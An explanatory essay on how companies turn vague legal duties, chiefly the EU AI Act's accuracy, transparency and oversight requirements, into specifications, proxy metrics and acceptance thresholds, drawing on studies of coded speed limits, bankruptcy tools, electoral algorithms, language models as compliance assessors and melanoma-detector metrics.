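# How Companies Turn Vague Legal Duties into the Behaviour of AI Systems

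## Why laws set vague duties, and who has to act on them

Article 15(1) of the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The current text, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition (*Article 15*), attaches no number to that level. Article 13(1) also requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret their output and use it appropriately, but it does not define how much transparency is sufficient.

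The examples of high-risk systems in the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, range from software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers to AI components in robot-assisted surgery. A provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, has to decide what "appropriate" means for its own product before its engineers can test whether the product meets that standard.

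Both articles contain vague duties, which are legal obligations written in open terms, with no number or procedure that settles when a company has met them. Laws on data protection, banking, lending, hiring and content moderation contain many more. The translation of a duty is the series of choices that turns the legal text into a specification, then a test, then the behaviour of a running system. Company staff make most of these choices.

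### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a 50 km/h speed limit, fixes in advance what the law requires. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", leaves that to judgement in each case. A technical standard is different: it is a document from a standards body on how to build or test something.

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) gives an example from water pollution. A rule lists the substances that nobody may release, whereas a standard forbids the release of "hazardous" substances and leaves a court to decide later whether a particular one was hazardous.

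The timing changes who pays to work out what the law requires. A rule is expensive to write because somebody has to study the substances first. A standard costs little to write, but every company must work out what it means before acting, and every court must work it out again. Suppose the research behind a rule costs €2 million, and each company would spend €20,000 more on advice under a standard than under the rule. The rule is then cheaper if more than 100 companies face the question. In general, a rule saves money when F < n × c, where F is the extra cost of writing it, n is the number of occasions on which someone must apply the law, and c is the extra cost per occasion of applying a standard. When conduct is rare, or different every time, the inequality fails and lawmakers do better to write a standard and leave the details for later.

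Kaplow's second point is that people are more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. Under a standard, some companies will underestimate what the law requires, and others will give up harmless activities because they cannot tell whether a court would object.

The difference between rules and standards is a matter of degree. A standard for hazardous substances works almost like a rule, whatever its wording, if everybody knows that courts will rely on a certain government study of them. Rules can also be subtler than standards. Kaplow pointed out that a tax code makes far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay.

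AI systems fit this scheme awkwardly because their providers cannot wait for a court to interpret the standard. A CV-sorting program that forwards some applications and rejects others needs a cut-off score on its first day, and it applies that score to every applicant. So the provider has to privately turn the standard into its own rule. Its competitors do the same work and may reach a different answer. On Kaplow's analysis, this duplication is an argument for a public rule, at least where many companies build similar products.

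### Why legislators leave the terms open

One reason not to write that rule is that the technology changes. An error rate that was respectable when Parliament voted may be poor two years later, and changing an EU regulation is slow. The amendment of July 2026 needed a Commission proposal, opinions from the European Central Bank, two advisory committees and the data protection authorities, and then agreement between the Parliament and the Council of member states. An open term can accommodate technical change without an amendment. *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, links the appropriate level of accuracy to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which rises as the technology improves.

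The same recital also refers to a system's intended purpose and conditions of use, which vary widely. No single error rate would suit both an exam scorer and a surgical robot, and a list of rates for every use would be long and would become incomplete as soon as someone thought of a new product.

Vague wording also makes political agreement easier, because negotiators who can't agree on a figure can often agree on a general term. This is hard to document, since they seldom record it as their reason, but the history of Article 4 is at least suggestive. The article originally obliged companies to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, which companies, especially small ones, found burdensome. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this with a weaker but still open duty rather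 than a fixed number of training hours. Companies must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

Legislators can make a term more precise when they want to. In the same amendment, they rewrote the definition of "safety component" because providers could not tell from the old one whether their systems counted as high-risk.

### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

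The AI Act leaves the missing detail to technical standards, an approach it takes from EU product-safety law. Since 1985, under a policy called the New Approach, EU laws on products such as toys and lifts have generally set only essential requirements, meaning the results a product must achieve. Harmonised standards set out how to achieve those results and test for them. These are European technical standards that the European Commission requests and later cites in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act count as essential requirements because the Commission used that term for Articles 9 to 15 in its request to the standards bodies.

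The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how these standards are made. The Commission sends its request to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI drafts the standards, with experts from industry, academia and civil society who apply through national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. An annex shows which clause covers which legal requirement.

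Citation gives the document its legal force. A provider that follows a cited harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then accept that the system meets the requirements the document covers unless they can prove otherwise. The document thus makes a vague duty work much like a rule, as Kaplow's government study did, although the wording of the law has not changed.

Providers do not have to take this route. They may interpret the legal text themselves, using any books or legal opinions they like, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, this gives them no presumption of conformity. An international certificate is not a substitute either. The existing international standard on quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, has goals and definitions that do not match the Act's, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

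In most cases, nobody outside the company checks the result before sale. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education. Of the systems it covers, only biometric ones, such as those for remote identification, can require assessment by an outside body. Providers of the others assess their own systems. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Providers of these systems follow the assessment procedure in the product law, which often involves an outside body. A CV-sorting program falls under Annex III, so the company's own reading of "appropriate" stands until an authority or a court challenges it.

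### Where the high-risk duties stand in December 2026

None of these duties binds high-risk systems yet. The original Act was to apply them from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to Annex I systems, and papers from before the amendment still give those dates. The European Parliament and Council moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Their reasons included late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. If a system is already on the market when the duties begin to apply, further units of the same type and model can be sold without new obligations as long as the design does not change significantly.

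The technical standards were considerably delayed. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025.

One harmonised standard, EN 18286, now exists. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires providers to run, as BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The other standards, including those on accuracy and transparency,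 were still in development in October. A provider can therefore gain a presumption that its procedures are in order, but no harmonised standard yet helps it decide how accurate its product has to be.

Critics have also objected to the secrecy of the drafting, because a technical committee may decide what "appropriate" means for a whole industry. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called on the Commission to make the process more open.

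By October 2026, the Commission had requested no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It instead refers providers to a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### The compliance team

A company's compliance team is the group of people who decide what a duty requires of an AI system and document that the system meets it. They rarely appear as a single department on an organisation chart. Lawyers decide whether the law covers the product and how risky a given reading would be. Policy staff follow official guidance and write the internal rules. Risk managers rank the possible harms and decide which ones need senior approval. Engineers choose the measurements, build the tests and change the system. If the law or a customer requires an outside audit, auditors compare the finished documents with the legal text or a technical standard.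 In a small company, two or three people may do all of this.

DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital policy department, sets out how the Code of Practice for general-purpose models divides responsibility for risk. Providers must assign four tasks: overseeing how the company handles risk, owning the risks (managing them day to day), supporting and monitoring those who do, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give the people concerned "appropriate" (again the Code's word) staff, money, information and computing power. The report itself translates the Code's wording and purpose into a detailed checklist.

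A decision by this team matters only if it changes what the system does, which it can do in roughly six places. Suppose the CV-sorting program marks down applicants who have a gap in their employment, perhaps for parental leave. The team could remove past decisions that show this pattern from the training data. It could change the training to penalise the model for relying on gaps. It could lower the decision threshold, the score at which the program forwards an application. It could add an output filter, a separate check that stops any rejection in which the gap weighed heavily. It could redesign the interface so that recruiters see a ranking with reasons instead of a yes or no. It could also send doubtful cases to a person for review.

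Lowering the threshold lets through more applicants of every kind but does not change the penalty for gaps. A team short of time will still be tempted to do it, because an engineer can change a single number in an afternoon, whereas retraining may take weeks and means running the tests again.

Legislators have begun to specify where companies can act. Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can also cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. In the recitals to the amendment, the European Parliament and Council suggested data cleaning, refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests), filters, limits on use and abuse detection. Safeguards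 are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A compliance team can use these suggestions to see where to act, but still has to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

### Proxy metrics

Nobody can measure "sufficient" directly, so the team picks a proxy metric and an acceptance threshold. The proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the law is about. The threshold is the value of that metric the team uses to decide whether to approve the system, block it or send it back.

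A proxy metric tracks the aim of a law if better scores go with better outcomes for the people the law protects, and if this remains true once the company starts trying to raise the score. Many metrics are informative only while nobody has a reason to raise them.

Article 14 of the Act, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. An employer might measure this by the share of the program's rejections that a recruiter opens before they go out. At first the figure may reflect real oversight, because recruiters open the files that look wrong to them. Then management sets an acceptance threshold of 95%. Recruiters start clicking through each file in a few seconds, so the score goes up but they catch fewer mistakes. The review has become symbolic compliance, which signals obedience but may do nothing for the law's aim.

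The employer could instead slip some wrong rejections into the queue and count how many the recruiters catch. Recruiters would find it much harder to raise that score without reading the files. But someone would have to decide beforehand which rejections are wrong, and Article 14 doesn't list any.

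## Writing a specification from a legal text

A specification is a document that sets out what a system must do in terms an engineer can build and test, so it should define which rejections count as wrong. Turning a law into a working system usually takes five stages. People read the legal text, settle on an interpretation, and record it in an intermediate document, such as an outline or a flowchart. Engineers then turn that document into code or a test, and someone approves the result.

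Suppose a company wants to show that its CV-sorting program is "robust", as Article 15 requires. A lawyer reads the article but skips the recital about the state of the art, and interprets robustness to mean that a CV's layout should not affect its score. This interpretation is sensible but leaves out other dangers, such as applicants who hide keywords in white text. The outline for the engineers includes two-column layouts but omits scanned pages. The engineers test the program on 500 PDF files because those are what they have. The manager who signs off sees that the program passed but cannot tell from the report that nobody tested a scan.

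Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the difficulty to the gap between professions. An engineer assessing robustness will look for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer reading Article 15 will think about obligations and the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's work. Their framework for learning from how organisations apply the AI Act, *MARLA*, sets out the order of the steps but deliberately prescribes no method for translating the law into a specification, partly because experts have not agreed on thresholds for many of the required properties.

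### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit is a rule in the legal sense, so it should be among the easiest laws to program. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, who each worked separately on a program to count violations and issue mock tickets. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog post *Strict-ish liability?*, the results ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

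The number of tickets depended on what counted as one offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver speeds for 90 seconds, a program might issue one ticket or 90. Police officers with speed guns seldom face this question, because they don't track a car continuously. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reported that the programmers also had to decide whether speeding for longer was a more serious offence. Another decision was whether to tolerate small excesses. On hilly ground the car exceeded the limit even with cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to comply.

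Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the programmers did not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, except for one who would if she had a back door for herself. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later attributed part of the problem to programmers having to make every decision about context in advance. A police officer can instead let a driver off after seeing what happened. In Kaplow's terms, the speed limit was a rule with some of its content missing, which the programmers supplied without any authority to make law.

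### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

None of those programmers had legal training. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) examined whether having a legal expert on the team helps. They asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that asks debtors questions and predicts whether the excerpt applies to them. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists. The other six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert, who was a second- or third-year law student with some professional experience. The researchers recorded screens and conversations and saved the code every thirty seconds, so they could often trace an error to the moment it arose.

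The excerpt lists debts that people still owe after bankruptcy: debts from fraud and similar wrongs, domestic support such as child support, and certain educational debts. A court can cancel an educational debt if repayment would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that they must consider each kind of debt separately, but "undue hardship" is vague, and they disagree about how to assess it.

The teams did badly even on the clear part. Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice about all three kinds of debt. Several teams thought debtors could escape a fraud debt by becoming students. One programmer remarked that this didn't seem right but was apparently what the text said. Other teams thought nobody who had ever paid child support could file for bankruptcy. Their tools stopped asking questions once a user mentioned child support, so they might never tell that person about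 relief from a student loan.

Eight of the nine teams without a legal expert made this kind of structural error, as did five of the six mixed teams. The samples are too small to show that lawyers make no difference, since one more correct tool would have doubled the mixed teams' success rate. But the recordings show why including a lawyer did not guarantee a correct tool.

The legal experts did not give their partners wrong information when they talked about the statute directly, but problems arose when they wrote their understanding down. Some of their outlines did not mark where the questions should stop. One flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, without going on to child support or student loans. In several teams, the legal expert gave no instructions for people with more than one kind of debt, so the programmer had to guess.

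The programmers then treated these documents as final. One legal expert noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must lie in the outline, and the team left the tool unchanged because the legal expert could not express the correction in the outline's terms. Testing might have caught such errors, but in half the mixed teams the legal expert did not take part in it. In one team where the expert did take part, the programmer found an error, ran the program again with slightly different answers, and said it worked, and the legal expert agreed to submit it.

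In the one successful mixed team, the legal expert read passages from court decisions aloud, and the programmer asked questions that led them to refine the design. The legal expert also asked what each program file did. By the end, the two could discuss programming problems in programming terms, and the legal expert wrote the final instructions as pseudocode, a plain-language version of a program with explicit "if" and "else" branches. The tool assembled its answer from separate pieces of advice on each kind of debt, so it could handle any combination of debts.

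The successful team without a lawyer also argued about the text. One partner thought the subsections depended on each other. The other looked up the citation, found an explanation from the nonprofit National Consumer Law Center, and talked the first partner out of that reading. In both teams, each partner could catch the other's misunderstandings.

### How "undue hardship" became stricter

None of the teams without a legal expert recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six of their tools showed users the phrase and left them to interpret it. Two used disability law's definition, which was written for employers. One tool omitted the exception and treated all student debt as impossible to cancel. Three teams had come across the courts' main test online but did not use it.

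That test, named after the *Brunner* case, applies in most regional circuits of the US federal courts. Debtors must prove that they could not keep up a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Two circuits are more lenient and weigh all the circumstances.

All six mixed teams noticed the ambiguity, and five of them resolved it more strictly than courts do. Half the mixed teams used only the *Brunner* test, the stricter of the two tests. Many legal experts also replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, roughly $30,000 a year for a household of four, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who earned more. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", but judges have allowed debtors more than that, including a television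 or a pet. The sixth team declined to interpret the phrase and told users to see a lawyer.

The legal experts chose these readings because they believed that software needs sharp categories. But sharp categories can also be lenient. A program can compare someone's income with twice the poverty line as easily as with the poverty line itself. The teams seem to have chosen a number that already existed, and it happened to be low. Escher and colleagues leave open whether programming tends to make law harsher in general, and evidence from six teams and one phrase is too limited to answer that question. Online platforms, however, have a separate reason to read content laws strictly, because they fear liability.

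The participants' approval was a poor guide to whether the tools were correct. Sixteen of the 19 computer scientists and four of the six legal experts would have put their tool on a public advice website. Fifteen of the computer scientists would have let court clerks use it to decide cases, but none of the legal experts would, and neither would the programmer on the successful mixed team. Some of the others thought their tools would be ready once someone had checked for bugs, but a test for bugs will not reveal that the programmer has misread the law.

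It is uncertain how much of this applies to companies. The participants were students and recent graduates who worked remotely for about three hours on average. They could search the internet but not consult a judge or regulator, and nobody required them to follow professional testing practices. Escher and colleagues think these conditions resemble work at nonprofits and hackathons, and caution against applying the results to large, well-funded projects. A bank would have months for the task and specialist testers who might well test a user with two kinds of debt. But its lawyers also write documents for engineers to implement, and its testers can only look for mistakes somebody has thought of.

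### An electoral law with several results

Even a careful team may find that the law allows more than one procedure. In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) applied Italy's electoral law to the votes from the 2022 Chamber of Deputies election. Crafa had earlier found three ways to turn one step of that law into an algorithm.

In this step, officials take the seats that parties and coalitions have won nationally and distribute them among 27 constituencies. In each constituency, a party's votes entitle it to some number of seats, usually with a fraction left over. Officials first assign the whole seats and then give the remaining seats to the parties with the largest fractions. They skip any party that has already reached its national total. The law does not specify how officials should combine these operations across constituencies.

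The order in which officials deal with constituencies can change which candidates win, even if the votes stay the same. Suppose a party is owed one more seat and has the largest fraction in two constituencies. If officials deal with the constituencies one at a time, the party takes its seat in whichever comes first, and the seat in the other goes to the next party in line.

When Coppola applied this one-at-a-time reading to the constituencies in 1,000 random orders, it produced 560 different outcomes. The reading that officials use gives the same result in any order, barring ties. When the constituencies follow the order of the official worksheets, switching from one reading to the other replaces four deputies with four others. A third reading leaves two seats that no rule in the text can assign.

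Eight people is a small difference in a chamber of 400, and the party totals are the same under those first two readings in the worksheet order. In 29% of the random orders, though, the one-at-a-time reading left one or two seats empty, and in another 9% it filled the chamber but changed the balance between parties. Coppola counts a reading as admissible if an algorithm can follow the text that way, which is a weaker test than whether a court would accept it. Officials also have a settled practice, so Italy does not choose a new reading at each election.

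Each word and sentence in the clause is clear, so a lawyer could read it closely without noticing a problem. The gap appears when someone tries to carry out the steps. Coppola also describes a similar gap that changed the result of a council election in New South Wales. The law was unclear about which transfer of votes counted as the "last" when several candidates won seats at once. The official specification explained the step one way in prose and another in pseudocode, and the certified software followed the defective reading.

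Coppola could check the program against official results. It matched them name by name for 389 of the 391 seats it modelled. The comparison was strict enough to expose misreadings of single sentences. The two mismatches were among four seats that the Chamber's elections committee was already investigating. A provider trying to work out what level of accuracy is "appropriate" has no comparable set of correct answers to check against.

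### Experts and language models as judges of compliance

Expert opinion is the nearest substitute for an official answer, so it matters how far experts agree. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) recruited six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, for *AIReg-Bench*, a test of how well language models assess compliance with the AI Act. Companies rarely publish their technical documentation, so the researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of such documentation for fictional high-risk systems, with uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt dealt with one article of the Act, on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The researchers steered about two-thirds of the excerpts towards non-compliance.

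Three experts scored each excerpt from 1, a very low probability of compliance, to 5, a very high one. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Two of the experts, one consistently harsh and the other consistently lenient, caused much of the disagreement, and without them alpha would rise to 0.786. On average, experts disagreed most about data and about Article 15, which requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". The widest split was over risk management for a credit-scoring system, which experts scored 1, 5 and 5.

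A company that hires one lawyer gets one of these scores and cannot tell whether its lawyer is the harsh one. It could pay for three opinions, but assessments are already expensive. Marino and colleagues cite an estimate of €7,500 per system.

That helps explain the interest in language models. Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same excerpts and compared their scores with the experts' median. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest on the main measure, with a weighted kappa of 0.863, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its score was within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst, at 0.624, mostly because it was lenient. It scored 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and only 1.7% lower. Instructions to be harsh and critical made GPT-4o less lenient, but its scores then matched the experts' less well on every other measure.

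Developers have released much stronger models since, so these figures probably understate what a company could now achieve. But the figures measure agreement with experts, who had no court rulings on the Act or technical standards to guide them, so a model can match a typical lawyer's judgement and still be wrong. The model also sees only the documentation, and Marino and colleagues warn that developers might word it to get a higher score from an automated assessor without changing the system.

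*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a tool that checks one AI system against several laws at once. The user first describes the system in a structured form called a model card, which took participants about 28 minutes to fill in. A language model then compares the card with the EU's AI Act and data protection regulation, privacy and AI laws from California and Colorado, and a proposed Canadian act. The check takes less than two minutes and costs about $3. It doesn't require a finished system, so a small team could run the check while the design is still easy to change.

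To test the tool, three licensed attorneys rated 324 pairs, each made up of a model card section and an article of the EU's AI Act or the California privacy law. They judged how relevant the section was to the article and how seriously it violated the article. Their agreement was again only moderate, at 0.59 for violations and 0.64 for relevance on a scale that runs up to 1. The tool's ratings correlated with the attorneys' median ratings at 0.63 for violations and 0.76 for relevance.

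Yang and colleagues also report that the tool came within one point of the attorneys on 94% of the violation ratings. This figure overstates the tool's usefulness, because its errors were smallest where violations were minor. It tended to score serious violations too low, and those are the cases in which a company most needs a warning. The twelve AI practitioners who tried it felt confident that they could identify risks from its reports, but the bankruptcy experiment showed that people without legal training can be confident in a tool that misstates the law.

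In both tests, the assessor judges a fixed set of documents once. Compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that real assessments often involve a long dialogue between lawyers, technical staff and regulators. The AI Act provides for such exchanges in regulatory sandboxes, where providers can try out systems under an authority's supervision. But as Buscemi and colleagues note, the July 2026 amendment gave member states until 2 August 2027 to set up their first sandbox, a year later than first planned. A provider in a country that waits until the deadline will have four months to consult its regulator in a sandbox before the duties for Annex III systems apply.

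## Accuracy duties as metrics and thresholds

Legal experts disagree about compliance with Article 15 partly because the article leaves so much to the provider. None of its first three paragraphs specifies a metric. The first requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The second requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy. The third requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for deployers.

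The word "accuracy" also causes confusion. Machine-learning engineers use it for one metric, the share of a system's answers that are correct. The Commission, in its request to the standards bodies, used it more broadly to mean how well a system performs its intended task. In data protection law, it refers to whether the records about a person are correct.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate enough. The provider decides which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what score to accept. Each is a technical choice that also settles which errors and harms are tolerable. Annex IV of the Act, which lists the contents of the technical documentation, requires providers to name their metrics, explain why these suit the system, and report the expected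 accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people. The provider makes the choices itself, but its documentation should therefore record much of the reasoning behind them.

### Selecting metrics

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the example of software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. They begin with an app whose makers advertised 99.8% accuracy. Such a figure means little by itself. Suppose 10,000 people each photograph a mole, and 20 of them have melanoma. A program that always answers "no" would be 99.8% accurate because it would be right about the 9,980 people without melanoma, but it would be useless because it would miss all 20 who have it.

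Suppose a working detector finds 95% of the melanomas and correctly clears 90% of the healthy people. It finds 19 of the 20 melanomas and raises 998 false alarms. It gives 19 + 8,982 = 9,001 correct answers, so its accuracy is about 90%. A provider that compared the two programs by accuracy would choose the one that never finds a melanoma.

Engineers sort a melanoma detector's answers into four groups. True positives (TP) are melanomas it flags, and false negatives (FN) are melanomas it misses. False positives (FP) are healthy people it flags, and true negatives (TN) are healthy people it clears. The usual metrics combine these counts in different ways.

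| Metric | Definition | Always "no" | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right: (TP + TN) / all | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| Recall | Share of melanomas found: TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy people cleared: TN / (TN + FP) | 100% | 90% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are right: TP / (TP + FP) | No alarms to count | 1.9% |
| F1-score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0% | 3.7% |
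| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | 50% | 92.5% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random harmless mole | 0.5 | At least 0.855 |

Most detectors give each mole a score and flag those above a decision threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores rank the moles, whatever threshold the provider later picks. The program that always answers "no" gives every mole the same score, so it ranks them no better than chance. The detector's recall and specificity imply an AUROC of at least 0.855, even though 98% of its alarms are false.

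A provider could thus describe the same detector with figures from 2% to 95%, all of them correct. Annex IV requires the provider to justify its choice of metric, but neither the Act nor any existing technical standard prescribes a metric for a given use or a form for the justification. An international technical report on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, does link the justification to the system's risks.

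### How a value judgement becomes a number

A missed melanoma may be fatal, while a false alarm gives a healthy person some worry and an unnecessary appointment. Accuracy counts both errors equally, but a provider can weight them differently when it sets the decision threshold.

Let p be the probability that a mole is a melanoma, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct answers cost nothing. Flagging the mole is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Clearing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The detector should flag the mole when clearing it would cost more:

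p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Collecting the terms in p gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1/101, or just under 1%. With the same photograph and the same model, a patient whose mole has a 4% chance of being melanoma goes home under the first ratio and sees a dermatologist under the second.

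The ratio can determine whether the detector is worth using. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 10, the program that always answers "no" causes 200 units by missing 20 melanomas, while the detector causes 1,008 through 998 false alarms and one miss. If a miss counts as 100 units, the totals are 2,000 and 1,098. At its present threshold, the detector is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm.

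The formula works only if p is a true probability, meaning that about 4 in every 100 moles scored at 4% are melanomas. If half the training photographs showed melanomas, the scores will probably be far too high for the general population.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the ratio itself is ethically controversial, because it assumes that one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. But refusing to name a ratio doesn't avoid the problem. The detector still needs a threshold, and by the same formula any threshold implies a ratio. A team that leaves the threshold at 50%, a common default, treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. Annex IV doesn't mention a ratio, but it requires a record of the main design choices and trade-offs, which a careful provider might take to include the ratio.

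### Balancing several metrics

Lowering the decision threshold finds more melanomas but usually makes precision worse, so providers tend to look at both recall and precision. They can combine the two in an F-score, of which the F1-score is the simplest version. With P for precision and R for recall, the general formula is:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Setting β above 1 favours recall, but it is hard to tell by how much. Suppose a second detector flags fewer cases, finding only 12 of the 20 melanomas but raising only 10 false alarms. A provider that considers a miss 200 times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the original detector, which causes 1,198 units of harm against 1,610 for the second. But if its engineers choose β = 2 to favour recall, the second detector scores 59% and the original 9%. They would have to raise β above 9 for the original to score higher.

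A weighted sum is easier to understand. With 80% of the weight on recall and 20% on precision, the original detector scores 76% and the cautious one 59%. An auditor can see at once from the weights how much the provider values each metric, though this gets harder as the provider adds more metrics.

The provider can also report each metric separately, but it then has to set an acceptance threshold for each. A strict threshold for recall and a lenient one for precision would prioritise recall, as a weight would, but keep both figures visible. A hospital that reads only a combined score cannot tell whether to expect missed cancers or unnecessary follow-up appointments. Annex IV requires separate figures for groups of people, not for metrics, although Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the same reasoning may apply to both.

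### Measuring on representative data

Engineers compute these metrics on a test set, which contains examples they kept out of training. Article 10 of the Act requires test data that suit the system's intended purpose, because a score predicts little about real use if the test set doesn't represent the people who will use the system.

Suppose the provider tests the original detector on 1,000 melanomas and 1,000 harmless moles. With the same recall and specificity as before, it raises 950 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so its precision is 90%. Among the 10,000 people in the first example, precision was 1.9%. Both calculations are correct, but a dermatologist seeing patients referred from that first group would be wrong to expect nine out of ten to have cancer.

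To make a test set representative, engineers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in each part of the data. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. Three bands of skin tone, two sexes and four age bands make 24 groups, but the invented population has only 20 melanomas. Engineers may therefore match each characteristic separately. The test set can then have the right shares of women and of people with dark skin, but hardly any women with dark skin.

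Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention other complications. Images may come from different devices, and some melanomas are harder to recognise than others. If one patient has supplied several photographs, keeping them all in either the training data or the test data gives a better idea of how the detector will do with new patients, but makes the photographs' characteristics harder to balance.

A system can meet an overall accuracy threshold and still perform poorly for one group. Suppose a larger test contains 1,000 melanomas, 950 on lighter skin and 50 on darker skin, and the detector finds 912 of the 950 and 30 of the 50. Its overall recall is 94.2%, which clears an acceptance threshold of 90%, yet it misses two in five melanomas on darker skin. The company has a duty to report accuracy by group, which should reveal this gap if it recorded skin tone. But the Act does not list which groups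 to report for each product or require every group to reach the overall threshold.

A small group's score may also depend heavily on chance, because it comes from only a few cases. Engineers often estimate the score's uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw many new test sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and measure how much the score varies. Other methods, such as conformal prediction, estimate the uncertainty of the model's individual answers.

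For very small samples, statisticians can calculate an interval directly. If a detector finds 30 of 50 melanomas, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 45% to 74%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall on darker skin. If it finds 19 of 20, the estimate is 95% but the interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%. That detector passes if the provider requires the estimate to exceed 90%, but fails if the lower end of the interval must exceed 90%. The Act prescribes neither policy. The stricter one is expensive because it requires more cases, and at the invented rate of melanoma, a provider would have to photograph 100,000 people to collect 200.

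### Setting the acceptance threshold

The word "appropriate" matters most in setting the acceptance threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital whose dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while other patients see a dermatologist only if their general practitioner notices something suspicious. A detector that replaces the yearly check would have to perform better than the dermatologists. A detector used to assist the general practitioner, or to decide which patients a dermatologist should see first, could perform less well and still be useful. If the detector makes an entirely new service possible, the provider has nothing to compare it with and has to judge directly how much harm is acceptable.

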